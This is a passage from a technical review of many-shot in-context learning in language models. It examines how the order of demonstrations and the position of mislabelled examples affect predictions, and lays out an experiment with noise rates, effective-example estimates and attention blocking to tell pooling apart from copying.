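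Each difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of at least one of the orders compared. In a prompt of 64 examples, a model with $\gamma = 0.9$ would give the ten most similar examples 65% of the weight if they came last and 0.2% if they came first, so it should have been sensitive to their order. But the result doesn't distinguish pooling from copying, since both predict it. Average scores can also stay the same while many individual predictions change, so the count of changed predictions is more informative.

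#### Grouping examples by label

One way of ordering the demonstrations greatly lowers accuracy even in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label. This made little difference when there were few demonstrations, because most labels appeared only once or twice. With 1,169 demonstrations on Clinic-150, it lowered the accuracy of the version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token context window by 25.7 points.

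Neither equal pooling nor copying by similarity predicts this loss. A steep discount predicts a much larger one. With 1,169 examples of 151 intents, each intent has about eight examples, so the last 19 messages in the sorted prompt cover only three or four intents, and the model would get nearly all queries about the other intents wrong. This Llama 2 scored at most 84.4% on Clinic-150. If it was close to that before the sorting, it still got nearly 60% of the queries right afterwards.

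Bertsch and colleagues conclude that a demonstration is more useful when the model can compare it with nearby demonstrations that have other labels, and that this comparison works only over short distances. The conclusion fits their test with restricted attention, where blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations were nearly useless. It fits less well with their view that long prompts help mainly by offering more examples to retrieve, because if the model only retrieved an example, its neighbours would make no difference.

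A milder discount, or a tendency to expect a long run of one label to continue, could also explain part of the loss. Either would make the last few intents far too common among the model's wrong answers, whereas a lack of nearby contrast should spread the mistakes over all intents. The distinction matters for experiments with wrong labels, because if the clerk's last 20 messages are all labelled "lost or stolen card", either their late position or the long run of one label could mislead the model.

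#### Worked solutions

Order may matter more when the demonstrations contain reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations with worked solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, and tried each set in five random orders. Scores varied little between orders on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks, and the researchers conclude that the variation on reasoning tasks grows with the number of demonstrations.

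Their check on a new set of examples supports that conclusion only in part. The standard deviation across the five orders rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.4 with 128 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.8 with 16 to 1.6 with 90 for Qwen2.5-14B. For Qwen3-14B it went from 0.9 to 0.8, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 3.6 with 16, 8.1 with 32 and 6.3 with 90. Five orders give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if the true spread never changed, a rise as large as Qwen3-8B's would occur by chance about one time in seven.

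Chung and colleagues also compared two deliberate orders of the same demonstrations. If each one is a point in a space of meanings, an order is a path through the points. One order kept this path as smooth as possible, and the other made it turn sharply. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B on geometry and number theory. The table gives the average advantage of the smooth order over those four combinations:

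| Demonstrations | Advantage of the smooth order |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 2.7 points |
| 64 | 2.4 points |
| 128 | 1.8 points |

The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, so order affects these models. However, its average advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that order matters more in longer prompts.

These results don't show that wrong answers do more damage in some positions than in others. In another test, Chung and colleagues filled the prompt with solutions that the model had written itself, all ending in a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.6% on geometry with 16 of these solutions and 23.6% with the dataset's correct ones. The spread between orders also fell, from 3.6 points to 0.7. For this model, being able to follow the solutions seems to matter more than whether their answers are right. A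 task where wrong answers do so little harm is poorly suited to testing whether their position matters.

#### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou placed a block of five demonstrations, always in the same order, at the start or end of the system prompt (the general instructions that come first), or before or after the question in the user's message. Across ten models and eight tasks, the start of the system prompt was usually the best position. Putting the block after the question changed more than 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. A likely reason is that these models process text from left to right, so they process the question before any demonstration. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the block's position.

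An advantage for demonstrations at the start of the prompt is compatible with a preference for recent ones. Moving the block of five demonstrations doesn't change their order, so the result can't show which of the five has the most influence.

### Moving the wrong labels

Very few experiments vary the position of the wrong labels in the prompt, and none seems to have done so for a large language model given a thousand examples.

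Kossen and colleagues came close to comparing a single block of errors with scattered errors. On two-label tasks, they gave models equal numbers of correct and flipped labels. The flipped labels filled the first half of the prompt, filled the second half, or alternated with the correct ones. A model that weighs all examples equally should make the same predictions in all three arrangements, but the predictions differed significantly in almost every combination of model and task. When the correct and flipped labels were in separate halves, the models leaned towards the rule that the second half followed, whether it was correct or flipped. The models' prior can't explain this, because it favours the correct labels in both cases.

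However, the effect of position is easiest to detect when half the labels support each answer, because even a slight preference for later examples then decides the result. At $\gamma = 0.999$, 100 wrong labels would hold 15% of the weight at the end of a 1,000-example prompt and 6% at the start, so on a two-label task they would do no harm in either place. With 400 wrong labels, the shares would be 52% at the end and 29% at the start, so the errors would change the answer only if they came at the end. Kossen and colleagues therefore show that a preference for recent examples exists, but not that it matters at ordinary noise rates. A solid block of flipped labels, unlike scattered mistakes, also looks like a change of task, which gives the model a good reason to follow the newer rule.

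Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, moved a single wrong demonstration through every position in the prompt and found that the loss of accuracy depended on its position. They tested four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on prompts of up to eight demonstrations. The models had to work out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for in one task and what invented words meant in the other, and could only guess at either without examples. One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and 58 at worst, and accuracy still fell when the prompt also held seven correct ones.

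A model that weighted all demonstrations equally would lose no accuracy with one wrong demonstration against seven correct ones. A model that copied one demonstration at random would lose 12.5 points with eight demonstrations and 25 with four, roughly the size of the average loss. But a loss of 58 points means that for most queries, a wrong demonstration in one position outweighed all the others. The models were also adopting the wrong rule, not just getting confused. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong demonstration turned a correct answer into a mistake, the mistake followed the wrong rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B.

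Jiao and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the early and middle layers that attend heavily to certain positions, regardless of what those positions contain. A second group of heads, in later layers, then reduced the support for the correct rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. This influence of position differs from both equal pooling and a search for similar examples. It is unclear how much of it would remain in longer prompts, where each position is one of hundreds.

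*From Compression to Expression* corrupted one demonstration at a time, at five positions from the first to the ninth, and found that later errors blurred the model's final internal representation of the task more than earlier ones did. The recency-weighted model predicts this result, since an error near the end has few correct demonstrations after it to undo the damage. But the test didn't measure accuracy at each position, and a blurred representation may still be clear enough to give the right answer.

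The only result on how the effect changes with length comes from small transformers trained from scratch on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. *Learning to grok* (2024) found that a single wrong example stopped affecting the deeper of two models once the sequence was long enough, and suggests that this model was using a weighted average of its examples. With long sequences, it also still performed well when about 40% of the labels, at random places, were wrong. The shallower model was not resilient in these ways. If language models behave like the deeper one, the large losses that Jiao and colleagues found with eight examples should shrink as the prompt grows. If they instead discount earlier examples at a fixed rate as steep as those fitted to the coin flips, a wrong label next to the query would do the same damage at any length.

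## How to run a test that separates the views

A small version of the test needs a thousand demonstrations and five wrong labels. Suppose the bank sorts its messages into only two kinds, card messages and top-up messages, and the prompt contains 500 of each. The experimenter picks a query about a top-up and mislabels the five top-up messages closest to it. In a second prompt, the five wrong labels go to top-up messages chosen at random, and in a third, to the five least like the query. The noise rate is 0.5% in all three prompts.

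If the model pools its examples, five wrong labels can't outweigh the other 995, so its answer stays the same in all three prompts. If it takes a vote among fewer than ten close messages, it gets the first prompt wrong but almost never the other two.

Zou and colleagues ran a similar test, removing the closest tenth of the demonstrations. But if the closest match is missing, a model can copy the next closest, which usually has the same label. Mislabelling the closest match instead of removing it gives the model a wrong answer to copy.

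### Building the prompts

To see whether anything changes with prompt length, the experimenter has to vary three things together: the number of demonstrations (16, 64, 256 and 1,024), the noise rate (0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 45%), and which demonstrations have the wrong labels. The two labels should be arbitrary symbols, say F and J, assigned afresh for each prompt. For one query, one length and one noise rate, the steps are:

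1. Put the messages in a random order, half of them from each kind.
2. For each place in the prompt, toss a biased coin that comes up "wrong" at the chosen noise rate, and mark those places.
3. For the random version, swap the labels at the marked places.
4. For the nearest version, first rearrange the messages within each kind so that the ones closest to the query stand at the marked places, then swap the same labels.
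5. For the farthest version, do the same with the messages least like the query.
6. For the clean control, use the same messages with their correct labels, in two different orders.

The three noisy versions then have the same sequence of labels from top to bottom. They also contain the same messages, with the same number of errors of each kind in the same positions. If the model answers them differently, the reason must be which messages have the wrong labels. The difference can't come from a preference for recent examples or from an uneven mix of labels, which Liu found can override everything else in a short prompt.

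The coin tosses also matter because they sometimes give a short prompt a majority of wrong labels by chance, which practically never happens in a long one. If the experimenter mislabelled exactly 30% of the demonstrations every time, an equal vote over the whole prompt would never go wrong, so the test could not show tolerance for wrong labels growing with prompt length.

The nearest version is most informative when only a few labels are wrong. At 30% noise and 1,024 shots, it mislabels about 150 top-up messages that all resemble the query and one another. A model that pools its examples sensibly might treat such messages as an exception to the rule, so a wrong answer would no longer be evidence of copying. The experimenter should therefore add prompts with one, three, five, ten and 25 wrong labels among the closest messages of the query's kind. The five-label comparison should start at 64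 shots, because a 16-shot prompt has only eight messages of that kind and five wrong labels would be most of them.

The main grid is practical to run, at roughly 190 million tokens. This assumes about 27 tokens per message and 300 queries, each run with 15 noisy prompts and two clean ones at each length. An open model gives the probability of each label directly, so one run per prompt is enough.

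### What each view predicts

The table gives the predicted share of queries on which wrong labels change a right answer into a wrong one. "Recency-weighted pooling" is the model described earlier, in which each step back from the query multiplies a demonstration's weight by 0.9. The last column is for 1,024-shot prompts with all the wrong labels at the end, which require one extra set of prompts.

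| How the model answers | Accuracy with clean labels | Five of 1,000 wrong, nearest | Five of 1,000 wrong, random | 30% wrong at random, from 16 to 1,024 shots | 30% wrong, all at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal pooling | High | 0% | 0% | 5%, falling to practically zero | 0% |
| Copies the closest one | High | 100% | 1% | 30% throughout | 30% |
| Vote among the closest five | High | 100% | Practically zero | 16% throughout | 16% |
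| Recency-weighted pooling | High | 0% | 0% | About 6%, falling to 3% | 100% |
| Relies on its prior | 50% | No change | No change | No change | No change |

With five labels wrong, the version that puts them farthest from the query should not lower accuracy under any of these views. Recency-weighted pooling still gives the right answer when the last five demonstrations are the wrong ones, because they have only 41% of the weight. A model that relies on its prior can only guess, since the labels are arbitrary, so it can be identified by its chance-level accuracy on the clean control.

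A real model probably won't match any of the rows exactly. If it doesn't, its results in the random version help show where it falls between copying and pooling.

### Estimating the effective number of examples

Suppose a model does a two-label task by taking an equal vote among $k$ demonstrations, and makes no errors when the labels are clean. Its error rate under random noise then depends only on $k$ and the noise rate. At 30% noise, an error rate near 16% at every shot count implies that the effective number of examples, $k_{\text{eff}}$, stays at about five. If the error rate instead falls from 16% at 64 shots to about 2% at 1,024, $k_{\text{eff}}$ has risen from 5 to about 25. The model has become more tolerant of noise, even though it uses the equivalent of only one demonstration in forty.

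For values in between, the mean and variance of the weighted vote give an approximate formula:

$$k_{\text{eff}} \approx z^2\,\frac{4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which the area under a bell curve equals the observed error rate. At 30% noise the fraction is 5.25. An error rate of 10% has a $z$ of 1.28, so $k_{\text{eff}}$ is about 8.6, and the exact count is nine. With 300 queries, if the measured rate is 16%, the true rate could easily be 12% or 20%, so an estimate of five means a true value between about four and seven.

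Clean accuracy is seldom perfect, and simply subtracting the clean error rate $e_0$ from the noisy one $e$ gives a figure that is too low. With two labels, noise also turns some wrong answers into right ones. If it flips answers equally often whether they were right or wrong, the share it flips is

$$q = \frac{e-e_0}{1-2e_0}$$

If a model answers 90% of queries correctly with clean labels and 77% with noisy ones, subtraction gives a difference of 13 points, which suggests seven votes, while the formula gives 16%, which suggests five votes.

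Equal votes are the hardest assumption to defend, but the other noise rates provide a check on it. Consider a model that copies the closest label on 30% of queries and pools everything on the rest:

| How the model answers | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| Vote among 9 | 2.0% | 9.9% | 26.7% |
| Vote among 25 | 0.04% | 1.75% | 15.4% |
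| Copies on 30% of queries, pools on the rest | 6% | 9% | 12% |

A test at 30% noise alone can barely distinguish the mixed model from a vote among nine, but at 40% the two are nearly 15 points apart. If no single value of $k$ fits all the noise rates, the model isn't taking an equal vote, and you can't infer much about any one query from an average $k_{\text{eff}}$.

The prompts with one to 25 wrong labels near the query give a second estimate. In an equal vote among the closest $k$ messages, the answer flips once more than half of their labels are wrong, so if answers typically flip at the third wrong label, $k$ is about five. If a model uses the closest tenth of a 1,000-shot prompt, its answer would not flip until the 51st. The comparison across prompt lengths again matters most, because the flipping point stays the same if the model uses a fixed number of neighbours and rises with prompt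 length if it uses a fixed share of the prompt. If this estimate is far below the one from random noise, a few close messages probably have much more weight than the rest.

### Ways to misread the results

#### Too little noise, or too much accuracy

Even at 30% noise, a majority vote among 101 or 401 examples is almost never wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish them. At 45% noise it can, because the error rates are about 16% and 2%. The lower noise rates are useful for measuring small values of $k_{\text{eff}}$, and the highest one for measuring large values.

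Recording the log-odds of the right label, and not just the answer, can also show damage before any answer flips.

#### Labels that mean something

Reversing labels does more harm on some datasets than on others. *Learn to Select* (2025), a study of how to choose demonstrations, found that it hurt most methods less in separating subjective from objective sentences than in judging sentiment. The researchers attribute this to the subtler line between subjective and objective, whereas swapping "positive" and "negative" contradicts the plain meaning of the text. An experimenter who used ordinary label names could mistake this effect of the labels' meaning for a difference in how models combine examples.

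Arbitrary symbols avoid the problem but may increase copying, since Zhao and colleagues found it strongest on tasks the models didn't recognise. The five-label comparison is worth repeating with the ordinary names to see how much of any copying remains.

#### The wrong idea of "closest"

BM25 scores similarity by counting shared words, so it would rate "I loaded money an hour ago and it never arrived" as hardly similar to "Topped up this morning, balance still hasn't moved", though the two complaints are the same. If the model copies from messages that the experimenter's ranking puts in the middle, the nearest version will do no more harm than the random one, and copying will look like pooling. The experimenter could make a second ranking with a network that compares the meaning of sentences, like the one Zou and colleagues used, and a third by comparing the tested model's internal representations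 of the query and of each message. Many failures in the nearest version under any of the three rankings would be evidence of copying.

It is also possible to do without a ranking. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry describe a standard way to find which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. It removes random subsets of the parts, records how the probability of the answer changes, and fits a weight to each part so that the weights of the parts left in add up to the observed probability. The random version of the noise test could supply the same kind of data. For one query, let $s_i$ be $+1$ if demonstration $i$ has the correct label and $-1$ if it has the wrong one. Over many random patterns of wrong labels, fit

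$$\log(\text{odds of the right label}) = b + \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The second expression is the usual $k_{\text{eff}}$, rescaled for weights that don't add up to one. Swapping a label also isolates the label's effect better than removing a message, because removal takes away the example's wording too.

The fit needs many prompts per query. With 1,024 demonstrations, it needs more than 1,024 patterns, unless the experimenter gives one shared weight to each group of messages, such as the closest five and the next twenty. Errors in the fitted weights also inflate the sum of squares and make $k_{\text{eff}}$ look too small, which would bias the test towards the copying view. To remove this bias, the experimenter can fit the weights separately on two halves of the data and multiply the two estimates of each weight instead of squaring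 one.

#### Long prompts that do harm by themselves

The test needs a control with correct labels at every prompt length, because accuracy can fall as prompts get longer and a reader might blame the wrong labels. On the tasks where similar examples help most, Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78.5 to 65.6 when the prompt grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Mistral Large fell from 77.8 to 61.9. Qwen2 72B stayed at 77.5. Most of these declines began at prompt lengths beyond the roughly 28,000 tokens that 1,024 bank messages take up.

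The clean control doesn't show whether length changes how a model weighs its examples. To test this, the experimenter can pad a 64-shot prompt to the length of a 1,024-shot one. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) used a similar control, replacing the demonstrations with random text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the random text produced 79% of the change in internal representation that the real demonstrations produced. If $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the same in the padded and plain 64-shot prompts, any rise at 1,024 shots comes from the added examples, not the length.

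#### Averages that hide flips

Padding isn't quite neutral either. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Average accuracy barely moved in most cases, but single answers did. They measured instability as the average absolute change in the probability of a correct answer:

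$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change on question $i$, and $N$ is the number of questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, changed by 0.0 points, while its instability was 4.3 points. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points. Gains on other questions roughly offset these losses, so neither shows up in the overall average.

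They tested irrelevant text, not wrong labels, but the noise test has the same weakness. If wrong labels spoil 20 answers out of 300 and correct 20 others, accuracy is unchanged and the model appears to pool its examples. It is safer to compare the model's answer to each query with its answer to the same query under a clean prompt. The two clean prompts, which have the same examples in different orders, show how many answers flip without wrong labels. Only flips beyond that number count as the effect of wrong labels.

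If a model returns text but no probabilities, the experimenter has to ask each question several times. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 answers per question with the irrelevant text and 20 without. Even when nothing has changed, if a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by resampling the answers given without the irrelevant text, and subtracted it.

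Their results also make it risky to reuse a list of fragile queries. The questions whose answers changed in one model had practically no correlation with those whose answers changed in another. Even within GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens of made-up words had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. The clean controls must therefore use the same model and prompt length as the noisy prompts.

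#### Models that look for the errors

A reasoning model that identifies and ignores wrong labels could pass the test without pooling its examples. Reasoning can also make answers more stable in ways unrelated to label checking. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step, its instability on the exam questions fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. The main run should therefore have reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting if it can't be switched off. A second run with reasoning on can show how much explicit checking adds. The written reasoning is worth searching for remarks about suspicious labels, though a model may discount an example without mentioning it.

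### Blocking attention to the closest demonstrations

With an open model, the experimenter can also test whether the wrong answers come from the closest demonstrations. This means rerunning the prompts in which five mislabelled neighbours led the model to a wrong answer, but stopping the query from attending to those five. If the model was copying them, blocking them should usually restore the right answer, while blocking five random demonstrations of the same kind should change almost nothing.

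The usual way to block attention to a token is to add minus infinity to a head's score for it before the softmax, as *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes for images. The token's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. This redistribution may disturb the model whichever tokens are blocked, so the comparison needs a random set of equal size. If the nearest five demonstrations received much more attention than the random five, a stricter control would block enough random demonstrations to remove the same total weight. The start of the prompt should stay unblocked because models work badly without it.

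Blocking the closest match is less informative in a clean prompt, because a model that copies can copy the next closest one without losing accuracy. Little or no drop in accuracy there is therefore weak evidence of pooling.

#### Indirect routes

Information about a blocked demonstration can still reach the answer through tokens that attended to it earlier. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about images, blocked the answer position from attending to the question. The model had been using that link, but accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2% because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content. Such indirect routes probably matter for text too. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested simplified versions of Google's Gemma 2 models, and those that passed no information between demonstrations did worse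 on most tasks than those that did.

Blocking the later demonstrations as well closes these routes, but it changes much more of the computation, and *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found the broader block less clean. A simpler way is to put the five target demonstrations last, so that no later demonstration can pass on their information, and block every query token from attending to them. The five random demonstrations in the control must occupy the same final positions, because a preference for recent examples would otherwise bias the comparison.

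The block can also apply to one attention head at a time. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) stopped induction heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the heads entirely. If blocking only the nearest labels in a few such heads restores the right answers, those heads are copying the wrong labels.

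#### Why attention weights are not enough

*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) measures a demonstration's effect by comparing attention's output with and without the demonstrations in the prompt. Computing $k_{\text{eff}}$ from the attention weights would be much easier, but the paper doesn't do this because a weight measures only how much of a token's content a head takes in. That content may be nearly irrelevant to the answer, and later layers may not use the head's output or may cancel it.

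Attention heads also differ too much to average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a small model for the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the answer, while another attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging attention over all heads gave a quite inaccurate measure of influence. Their method learns from random removals how much to rely on each head, and then does about as well as running many removals for every new answer.

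Across ten models, Ovcharov found almost no correlation (0.02) between the share of attention that went to the demonstrations and the accuracy they added on news topics. Blocking attention to the demonstrations in Llama 3.3 70B raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%. That is a difference of only seven of 204 queries, in one compressed copy of the model, but it shows that a model can attend to an example without being helped by it.

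Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured contributions more directly. They let the last token attend to the query and just one demonstration at a time, and recorded the resulting function vector, a compact encoding of the task. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors came close to the vector from the full prompt, explaining at least 87.5% of its variance on average, as we would expect if the model pools its examples. However, the prompts had only three to ten demonstrations of simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, apart from a preliminary check with 20. They also fitted one weight for each position in the prompt, so the fit couldn't show whether the example closest to the query got extra weight. Fitting one weight for each similarity rank instead would give another estimate of $k_{\text{eff}}$.

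One of their findings affects how to interpret the noise test. When some examples fitted several possible rules, the heads shifted attention towards those that fitted only one. In one task with ten examples, three fitted only one rule, and their share of the attention rose from 32% to 61% when the examples could attend to one another. Wrong labels also create conflict, so a model may change how much weight it gives each example as the noise rises. A $k_{\text{eff}}$ measured at 40% noise may not hold at 10%, so the experimenter should report one for each noise rate before combining them.
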